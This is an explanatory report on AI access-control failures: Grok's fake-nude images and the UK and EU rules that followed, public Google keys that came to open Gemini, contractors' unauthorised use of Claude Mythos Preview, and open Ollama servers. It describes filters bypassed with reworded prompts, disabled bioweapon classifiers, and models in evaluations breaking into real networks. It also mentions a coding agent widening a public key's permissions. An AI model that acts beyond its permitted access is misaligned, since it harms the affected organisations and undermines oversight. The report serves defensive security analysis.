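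Where a company should enforce a rule depends on the rule. A paywall belongs in the account system, as long as every product checks the same account. A regional block fits the shared service, but each product must send it the user's location. Almost no one has a legitimate reason to generate sexual images of children, so a company has little reason not to block them in both the model and the shared service.

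None of this can be done well in a weekend, and X was under pressure to act fast. But a company with a shared service can switch off all editing of photos of real people while it works out something better, instead of having to find every interface and switch the feature off in each. Switching it off would have left xAI without a popular feature for some weeks, which the paywall avoided.

### What British regulators could reach

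Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of such images spreading on its network and whether it had taken them down quickly. Ofcom called X's new measures of January 14 a welcome development but kept the investigation open.

The legal duties also depended on the interface. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the Online Safety Act broadly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users encounter each other's content. If the Grok account on X makes a fake nude, other people can see it, so X has duties to prevent and remove it. The standalone app would show the same picture only to the person who asked for it. Under the Act, that picture counts at most as pornography, which the provider has to keep behind an age check, unless the chatbot searched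 the web to make it or lets users share it with each other. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, though it was considering a case against xAI over age checks.

Other British rules don't have this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the same day, covering how they developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. Since February 6 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, whichever tool a person uses. New offences also cover the tools themselves. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (Home Office, 2026), issued in October, gives police guidance on these offences.

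Ofcom's own case has moved slowly. In February and March, its researchers tested X, including Grok on X, with accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) states that the case was narrowed to illegal content on October 14. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age, but that problem was unrelated to Grok and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision on the illegal images, and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

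### The European ban on "nudification"

The European Union first used a platform law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission opened a case under the act on January 26. The case concerns the deployment of Grok's functions in X, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, when Vergnolle wrote about it.

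Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X produced under this law and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In her analysis, Grok has three variants, and X should have assessed it whether it is part of X's own service or a related system. This is a legal version of the garden shop's inventory problem, except that X is very unlikely to have forgotten about Grok.

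The newer rule, a ban on nudification apps, concerns what an AI system can produce, wherever people use it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It has applied since December 2, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to amendments by the Council and the Parliament in 2026, after the Grok scandal.

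*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban on AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A large company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

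A capable image model can draw almost anything, so the lawmakers had to decide when the capability itself becomes illegal. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, as with an app sold for undressing people. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it. A reworded prompt that works repeatedly, like the ones The Verge found, would probably meet this second test, though a one-off picture probably wouldn't.

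The regulation lets the provider choose where to put its safeguards. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and restricting use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. Under this rule, xAI could not answer Bouchaud's finding about Grok.com by pointing to a filter on X. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. Most of the burden therefore falls on the company that supplies the model to all the products, which is usually best able to fix them all.

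The ban doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so a fake photo of a colleague in an ordinary bikini falls outside it. X's rule of January 14 was stricter on that point. It isn't yet settled how strict the ban will be in practice, because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

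*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban through when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one. That complaint is fair for Grok inside X but weaker for Grok.com, which the older law covers only if the Commission agrees that the standalone service is part of X or related to it.

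The new regulation makes a very large platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining any AI system built into the platform. If X again leaves Grok out of its next report, there will be no assessment to start from, though the EU's AI Office can still investigate a breach afterwards.

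## Google's public website keys that came to open Gemini

A month after the Grok scandal, it came to light that strangers could reach Google's Gemini models through Google API keys on many websites. The websites' owners had put the keys in the public code of their pages years earlier, as Google had instructed. The keys later began to work for Gemini too, without any change to the websites.

### How a map key came to work for Gemini

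Customers of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software services, organise their work into projects. In each project they switch on the services they want, such as Google Maps, and create API keys for using them. Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, made the problem with these keys public in February 2026. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Google used the same key format both to identify a project publicly, so that Google knew whom to bill for a map, and to prove that a program had permission to use something private. All the keys begin with "AIza", so nobody can tell what a key is for by looking at it.

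Suppose the garden tool shop added a map of its branches to its website in 2022. A visitor's browser needs the shop's API key to load the map, so the shop's developer pasted the key into the page, following Google's Maps documentation. Google also told developers that API keys were not secrets, in the security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps. Anyone could copy the shop's key but could do little with it except load maps at the shop's expense.

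The developer left the key on its default setting, "Unrestricted". In 2025, a colleague switched on the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea, and from then on the map key also worked for Gemini. The colleague may not have known that the map key existed. Google didn't ask the colleague to confirm the change, and it didn't email the developer. Neither employee had made a mistake under the rules at the time.

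An unrestricted key works for every service currently switched on in its project, so if a project has ten such keys, switching on Gemini gives all ten access to the model. A restricted key works only for the services on its own list, so switching on a new service doesn't expand its access.

An inventory of the kind OWASP recommends would have gone out of date unnoticed. The entry "public key, used for maps" would have been complete in 2022 but dangerously incomplete in 2025, although nobody had changed the key or the page. Google's documentation had the same problem. In *Google's Documentation Says API Keys Are Secrets and Also Not Secrets*, Dhayabaran V (2026) found two Google pages, both online in March, that told developers they could safely embed Firebase keys in public code but should treat a Gemini key like a password.

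### Counting the exposed keys

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also worked for Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself.

Leon describes how the company found one of Google's own keys in the code of a product's public website and used it to ask the Gemini API which models were available. The API would have refused a key without access, but it returned the list. The test was fairly harmless because it opened nobody's files, and Google had confirmed that researchers were allowed to run it. Nothing on the page used generative AI, and old copies in the Internet Archive showed that the key had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

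There were probably more than 2,863 such keys on the web, because Common Crawl doesn't copy every page. The count also doesn't show how many owners had stored anything private in Gemini, or how many of the keys thieves had already used.

Mobile apps have the same weakness, since anyone can unpack an Android app and search its code. The mobile security company Quokka scanned 250,000 apps for *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, which the trade publication PPC Land dates to February 27, 2026. It found Google API keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000 apps, and more than 35,000 different keys in total. Quokka didn't report testing whether the keys worked for Gemini, so the scan doesn't show how many of these apps exposed access to it.

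*Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI*, by the security company CloudSEK, reports that test on a smaller group, the 10,000 Android apps with the most installs. CloudSEK tried each key it found on Gemini, and 32 keys in 22 apps worked. If these apps contained keys as often as the apps in Quokka's scan, about one in 180 of the apps with a key had one that worked on Gemini. This estimate is rough, because the makers of popular apps may be more careful than most, or more likely to have switched on Gemini, but it suggests that far fewer than 99,000 apps were at risk. The 22 apps had more than 500 million installs in total. One was Google Pay for Business, so Google had made the same mistake in an app as on its website.

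*Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, presents the 35,000 keys Quokka found as in line with the keys the other two companies tested. This makes it easy to overlook the difference between finding a key and testing it.

### Stored files and large bills

Someone with a working key could query Gemini and also access the files and prompts a developer had stored in the Gemini API. Developers upload files there for the model to work with, and store long prompts to avoid sending them again. According to PointGuard AI's *Hardcoded Android Keys Opened Gemini to Anyone on the Wire*, CloudSEK's researchers accessed audio files that people had uploaded to ELSA Speak, an app for practising spoken English. Those people had no way of knowing that the app contained a Google key or what the key gave access to.

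The thief can also use the model at the key owner's expense, as happens with computing time stolen from exposed servers. Leon estimated that the charges could reach thousands of dollars a day. PointGuard AI lists reported bills of $15,400 for a developer working alone, about $128,000 for a Japanese company, and $82,314 in 48 hours for a team in Mexico. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds a small Canadian business billed $10,000 and a developer who spoke of $1 million.

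These figures come from the owners' emails, chat messages and forum posts. Some thieves may have found the keys somewhere other than a web page or an app, since keys also leak through shared code and infected laptops. But a thief who found a public key needed no skill to use it, and could also use up the owner's quota, which would stop the owner's own Gemini service from working.

As with the garden shop's copied chatbot key, Google's safeguards still applied, but Google couldn't tell the thief from the owner. Google acknowledges in its instructions for Gemini keys that a standard key doesn't identify the caller.

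### Flaw or misconfiguration

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google answered that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected, and on December 1 it sent examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys. By December 12 Google had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause. In January it classified the problem as a privilege escalation, a flaw that lets someone gain more powers than they were meant to have. Truffle Security had given Google 90 days before it would publish. The underlying fix wasn't ready when that period ended on February 19.

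Google's first answer has some merit. Owners could restrict any key to particular services, and the Cloud console displayed a warning about unauthorised use when someone created an unrestricted key. An owner who ignored the warning and then published the key had some responsibility for the result.

Leon replies that the order of events makes this a flaw. The Gemini API didn't exist when the shop published its map key, so the developer had no reason to block the key from using it. Google later gave sensitive access to keys it had told people to publish. He also blames the default setting, because someone who makes a key for a map shouldn't have to know about every other service in the project. And if Google's engineers made this mistake, he thinks it's unrealistic to expect every other developer to avoid it.

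Leon's argument is convincing for keys that are older than the Gemini API. It is weaker for keys created later in projects where Gemini was already enabled, since their owners could have found out at the time that the keys would give access to Gemini. Leon doesn't say how many of the 2,863 keys fall into each group. For both groups, only Google could fix the problem everywhere at once. A stranger could find out whether a key worked with Gemini by sending one request. Owners could check the settings of every key in every project, but most had no reason to suspect a problem.

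### Google's repair

Google introduced a separate kind of key for Gemini, the authorization key or "auth key". Each auth key belongs to a service account, a Google Cloud identity for a program rather than a person. Google handles requests made with the key under that identity, so the owner can decide what that program may do. By default, auth keys work only for Gemini, and Google promises to disable them quickly if its systems detect a leak. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, auth keys became the default for new keys on May 28.

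| Date in 2026 | Change | Keys affected |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 | The Gemini API blocks dormant keys | Unrestricted keys that nobody had used for a long time |
| May 28 | Google AI Studio, the company's site for Gemini developers, issues only auth keys | New keys |
| June 19 | The Gemini API rejects unrestricted keys | All unrestricted standard keys |
| September (planned) | The Gemini API rejects standard keys | All remaining standard keys |

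The June step closed the route Truffle Security had found. If the garden shop's map key remains unrestricted, it can still load maps but no longer works for Gemini. Google had also begun to require at least one restriction on every new key made in the Cloud console.

A standard key whose list included both Maps and Gemini still worked after June, even on a public page. The September step was meant to deal with such keys. No key format can protect an owner who publishes a Gemini key, as the garden shop's developer did with the chatbot's key, but fast leak detection may limit the damage.

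Owners could also make mistakes while following Google's advice. In a forum announcement about the June change, Google told customers with unrestricted keys to restrict them to the Gemini API or create new ones. Restricting a key to Gemini is fine if only a private server uses it. But if the shop did this to its map key, the map would stop loading, and anyone who had copied the key could keep using Gemini, because the key on the public page would now be a properly restricted Gemini key. The shop should instead restrict the old key to Maps and create a separate one for Gemini. Google's longer instructions explain this.

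It is unclear whether Google carried out the September step. Google told customers to move to auth keys before September 2026 but named no day. Abbi Labs, a security firm, last updated its guide *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* on November 29. The guide, which draws on Google's documentation, describes the rejection of unrestricted keys as in force but doesn't mention a cut-off for all standard keys. A guide on this subject would probably have mentioned one if it had happened, so Google may have postponed the step, but this is weak evidence.

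The change caused trouble for some developers before any general cut-off. Auth keys begin with "AQ." instead of "AIza", and some third-party software didn't recognise them. A user of the automation tool n8n posted *Request to Restore Standard ‘AIza’ API Key Format for My Account* on Google's developer forum, asking for the old format back until such tools caught up. Google answered a similar request in *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration* by confirming the move to auth keys and inviting reports of incompatible software. A third user complained in *AQ. key 401 ACCESS_TOKEN_TYPE_UNSUPPORTED* that Gemini rejected a correctly configured auth key. Someone else in that thread had seen a similar error after loading a key wrongly, but another person had the same unexplained problem, so the cause isn't settled. These few forum posts don't show how common such problems were.

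Google notes that requests made with auth keys don't appear in Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts, so an owner looking for signs of theft will have to check elsewhere, such as in the billing records.

### Keeping new services away from old keys

Google could have avoided most of this by keeping the Gemini API off by default for every existing key. Developers would then have had to add Gemini to an old key's list of allowed APIs before using the key for it, which would have given them a reason to check where the key was.

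Developers generally dislike such rules because they have to set up each extra permission, and a program fails if they forget one. That is presumably why the default was so permissive. But no existing program depended on the Gemini API when Google launched it, so excluding old keys then would have broken nothing. By June 2026, working products were calling Gemini with unrestricted keys, and their owners had to change the keys or the products would fail.

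A warning would have been easier to add than a new default, and Quokka argues that platforms have a responsibility to tell users when the security of their credentials changes. However, an on-screen warning reaches only the person who switches on Gemini, and at the garden shop that person didn't know about the map key. A useful warning would have to list the project's unrestricted keys and go to the people responsible for them, some of whom will have left.

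Expiry dates deal with a different problem, forgotten keys. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026), OpenAI added them in September 2026, along with a maximum lifetime that an organisation can impose on its keys. But the garden shop always needs a working map key, so it would replace an expired key with another public one, which would also open Gemini if it were unrestricted.

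Faster cancellation has a similar limit. Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes a common standard under which any leaked key would stop working within sixty seconds of its discovery. Google's keys can work for up to 23 minutes after deletion, according to tests by the security company Aikido, reported in TechNadu's *Google API Keys Remain Usable After Deletion for up to 23 Minutes*. Google told Aikido that it would not fix the delay. At the rate of the $82,314 theft, 23 minutes would cost an owner about $650, a small amount compared with the loss over the two days before. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a leak. A map key is supposed to be public, so a scanner that finds one on a web page can't treat it as leaked without first checking what it opens. Leon therefore wants separate formats for public and secret keys, which Google's auth keys now partly provide.

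Google has since tightened another default in Firebase. App developers can call Gemini through Firebase AI Logic, and App Check can verify that each request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Google began requiring App Check for new projects in the summer and announced that it would require it for all others on November 2. Older versions of an app that lack the check lose access to Gemini until their users update. Developers can postpone the change until January 21, 2027, but Google warns that their Gemini access stays open to abuse in the meantime.

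A safe default doesn't prevent someone from deliberately giving a public key access to Gemini. Abbi Labs describes how this happens when people build apps with AI coding agents. The agent needs a key for a new AI feature, finds the Firebase key already in the code, and adds Gemini to the key's list of permitted services.

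## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model reached through an outside contractor

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, apparently on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had decided not to sell this model to the public, unlike the model that Google's public keys opened, which anyone could have paid to use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026), which reports test results, describes it as the company's most capable model to date. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, Anthropic did not release it generally. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized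 access to Mythos AI model* (2026) puts the number of firms at 40. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic soon used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. It mattered who had the model because someone with worse intentions could have used the same ability to collect flaws without disclosing them.

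### What Bloomberg reported

On April 21, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day it was announced. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's models through work for a contractor that evaluated the models, and the group had guessed where Anthropic hosted Mythos.

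Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes more of Bloomberg's story, including that the forum's members look for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and had given Mythos no hacking tasks. They asked it for things like simple websites, partly to keep Anthropic from noticing the group. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

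Nearly all of this relies on one person, who spoke anonymously for fear of reprisal, although Bloomberg also saw documentation. The source knew a good deal about the group and may have wanted it to look harmless, so the statement that nobody tried any hacking deserves the most caution.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' environments, and said it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment. CBS News explains that these vendors help Anthropic develop its models. The group therefore didn't get in through Apple, Nvidia or any other company that had received Mythos to look for flaws. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* likewise cites people who linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the production API that customers use.

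News reports differ on who the users were. Tom's Hardware reported that the contractor opened the model to colleagues, while Bloomberg described the users as members of an online forum. Colleagues might at least have signed the vendor's confidentiality agreement, but nobody had vetted the members of a forum.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic gave a fuller account on August 14, in one of its periodic risk reports on its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April. It then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and write examples for AI models, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview for roughly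 two of those weeks, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

The Next Web doesn't connect this account with Bloomberg's story, but the two very probably describe the same incident. The month, the model and the kind of vendor match, and the period from April 7 to April 21 is exactly two weeks. If Anthropic received the tip around the time Bloomberg published, the 90 minutes can be consistent with Bloomberg's statement that the group was still using Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated that statement on April 23, but was relaying Bloomberg's report and hadn't checked the access again.

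| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission | Anthropic confirmed it |
| They could use it for about two weeks | Anthropic's finding, which fits the start date from Bloomberg's source |
| The users belonged to a private online forum | Bloomberg's source; Tom's Hardware describes colleagues of the contractor |
| They gave the model no hacking tasks | Bloomberg's source alone |
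| They could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic confirmed only that they used more than one model outside their work |

The risk report also disclosed a larger problem on the same vendor platforms. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. The workers had been vetted by the vendors but not by Anthropic, which thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

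To check for misuse, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the workers had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly reassuring about the biological risk, as long as Sonnet 5 didn't overlook much, but less so about how well Anthropic knows the routes to its own models. In its previous risk report, in February, the company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, even though tens of thousands of people were using them. The garden shop's manager made the same mistake about the test copy with its filter off. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic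 Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least this bad and was surprised that the company chose to disclose them, though his favourable view assumes that it didn't leave out anything worse.

### Why a list of organisations isn't a list of people

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reckoned that 40 companies meant thousands of people with access, and that each addition to the group made the model more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

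A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 3,000 people have access, and each has a one in 10,000 chance each month of sharing it with a friend or having a credential stolen. The chance of at least one leak is then about one in four in the first month and about five in six over half a year. With 50,000 people, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, the same rate would produce an average of five leaks a month. The rate is invented, and real people don't leak independently of each other, but a much more careful workforce would only delay a leak.

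However, the contractors who let the group in worked for vendors that helped build the model, not for the companies Lindner had in mind, which received it to repair their software. Anthropic could have vetted every employee of every Glasswing partner and still had this incident. Any developer needs people to use a model before its release, if only to test it.

Even an organisation that belongs on the list extends access to other people and systems. Suppose a bank joins so that its security team, made up of twelve employees and five consultants from another firm, can examine its payment software. The team creates an account for a program that runs scans overnight, and everyone on the team knows the password. One of the consultants copies the setup to a test environment to avoid disrupting the real one. Anthropic has added only the bank to its list, but seventeen people and a program can now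 use the model, across two environments, and some of those people work on laptops that the consultancy manages. When a consultant moves to a different client, the bank may forget to change the password, and Anthropic won't know that it needed changing.

A US Commerce Department order exposed the same gap in June 2026. It required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, its public version. Anthropic knew which organisations were its customers, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, it had no reliable way to check individual users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. It restored access gradually after negotiations.

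Some people also suspected that a more dangerous group had got in. Lindner argued in April that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China must already have done so, but this is a guess. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said that the June order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed the model. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the matter in their talks. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim or connected it with the contractors.

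A partner's environment can also let a model out. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills on practice networks that outside partners build, and it switches off the usual safeguards to see what a model can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed environments at one partner, Irregular, to the internet, and that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the connection. Anthropic began its review in July only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. The review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. Anthropic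 then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents, all in evaluations built by Irregular, and nothing else of similar severity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes requirements that Anthropic has since set for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

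### Measures that would have mattered

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recommends least-privilege access for outside workers in limited releases, which means giving each of them only the access the job requires. For a restricted model, this comes down to a permission for one person to use one model. A worker who rates answers from an older model can use that model and no other. When the developer adds a new model, nobody can use it until someone grants permission. Google's old map keys lacked this default.

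This measure would probably have mattered most. A commenter on Slashdot asked how much effort it could have taken to create a few more permissions for a model Anthropic considered so dangerous. The commenter was guessing about how Anthropic's systems worked, but the question is fair. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, so the key they obtained evidently gave them more access than that work required. The flaw that gave them the key also shows that limits on a contractor's own account don't help if the contractor can get a key that belongs to a program. The program's key therefore needs its own short list of permitted models.

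Developers should also assume that outsiders will learn the address of any model, by guesswork or from a leak, so knowing the address should not be enough to gain access. If the server checks every request for permission to use that particular model, a correct guess produces only an error message. Chandramouli and Butcher's advice to treat internal and external callers alike leads to the same design. The check fails if the permissions are too broad, however, and a server that accepts any valid key for any model would still have let the group in.

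The next safeguard is an alert for any use of a model outside a worker's assignment, which could have ended the access on the first day. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests will not flag someone building a simple website, but a labelling contractor's credential should not be used to call an unreleased hacking model, whatever the request. This alert requires an up-to-date record of each worker's assignment, which the vendor and the developer would have to update regularly as tens of thousands of workers come and go.

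Faster revocation would have made little difference. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain access that had lasted about two weeks, so even instant revocation would have shortened the exposure by less than half a percent. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the access, which it discovered because somebody told it.

Separate accounts take longer to set up than a shared one. A security team that has to wait two days for a new colleague's permission will be tempted to lend that colleague a password, so a developer that makes approval too slow may cause the informal sharing it wanted to prevent.

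### Defenders outside the list

Members of a private online forum were using Mythos while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reportedly was not. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that CISA was not part of Project Glasswing. The agency's job includes warning American organisations about the kind of flaws Mythos finds.

Smaller organisations have a similar complaint. A local hospital benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, because its staff use the browser, but no Glasswing partner is likely to examine the booking system that a contractor wrote for the hospital ten years ago. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt small companies most, and he sees no chance of defenders keeping up with attackers without using AI themselves. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*,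 argues that AI finds and exploits flaws so fast that defenders are left exposed. If Schappert is right, each month a defender waits for access is more dangerous than it used to be.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders who already have access. In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers warned that customers may avoid building American models into critical work if those models can suddenly become unavailable, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. They also cited the refusals that had led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model after its systems were breached.

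Some evidence suggests that restriction helps. In a threat report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits to the safeguards on those two models. The finding covers only what Anthropic detected, and in April the company learned only from an outside tip that someone was misusing access to Mythos Preview. The attackers also did considerable harm with weaker models that anyone can buy.

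How many defenders to admit depends partly on how much harm a leak would do. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within hours, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights. That is a reason to admit more defenders than one would trust with a copy, but not to admit everyone, since a competent attacker with two weeks of undetected access could find many flaws and exploit them long after losing access to the model.

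### Vetted access now

Anthropic still releases one model under two sets of safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. rud.is (2026) described access to Mythos 5 in August as invitation-only, so defenders whom Anthropic wouldn't have thought to invite can now apply.

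This arrangement gives the hospital most of the model's abilities immediately. If its technicians need help that Fable's safeguards block, the hospital still has to qualify for Mythos. Anthropic must decide whether each applicant is what it claims to be, and some customers open fraudulent accounts even for ordinary models. Approval goes to an organisation, whose staff may share passwords or bring in consultants, so Anthropic also has to monitor how the model is used afterwards.

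To monitor its strongest models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days. This caused trouble with large customers such as banks, law firms and drug companies, which work under rules about who may see their confidential material. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the difficulty was that Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders, while these firms already have staff with the clearance and training to review such material.

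Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as combining zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data, with automated monitoring for misuse. The logs stay in the customer's cloud, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic runs the detection system, but its employees don't review the conversations. More than 100 customers contributed to the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security cautions that this feedback came from large buyers who chose to take part, not from a survey of the market.

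For the bank with five consultants, this could work better than review by Anthropic, because the bank can find out whether a consultant had a reason to run a scan at three in the morning. A reviewer at Anthropic would see only a plausible request from an approved customer. But the bank would also be investigating its own people, and it may be slow to tell Anthropic about something embarrassing. If an attacker divided a project among stolen accounts at several companies, each company's staff would see only their own part of it. Anthropic's automated system would have to connect the parts, and no Anthropic employee could read the conversations to check its conclusion.

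## Self-hosted models and gateways left open on the internet

Anthropic still controlled the Mythos Preview service, so it could cut off the contractors using it. People who download an open-weight model run it on their own machines, and thousands of them have left those machines open to anyone who finds the address.

### How a private model becomes public

Many of them use Ollama, a free program that downloads a model, runs it and provides an API for other software. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, so it accepts requests only from the computer it is running on. Since other computers can't connect, the API doesn't require a password. One setting changes the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept requests over every network the computer is connected to, still without a password.

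Suppose the garden tool shop's developer installs Ollama on an office computer to draft product descriptions. A colleague wants to use it too, so the developer changes the setting to let Ollama accept connections from other computers. The office router blocks unexpected connections from outside, so only people in the office can reach the model. A month later the developer rents a faster server from a hosting company and copies the setup to it, including the changed setting. The rented server is connected directly to the internet, so now anybody can use the model. The developer tests it from the office and it works, but that test doesn't show that people elsewhere can connect too.

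Some people expose a model without changing the setting. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that many install Ollama through Docker, a tool that packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the API reachable from outside the machine. The widely used Linux firewall ufw doesn't block this access, because Docker routes the traffic around it. Other products can also open the API. One way of setting up Nvidia's NemoClaw on Windows exposed it without a login, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026).

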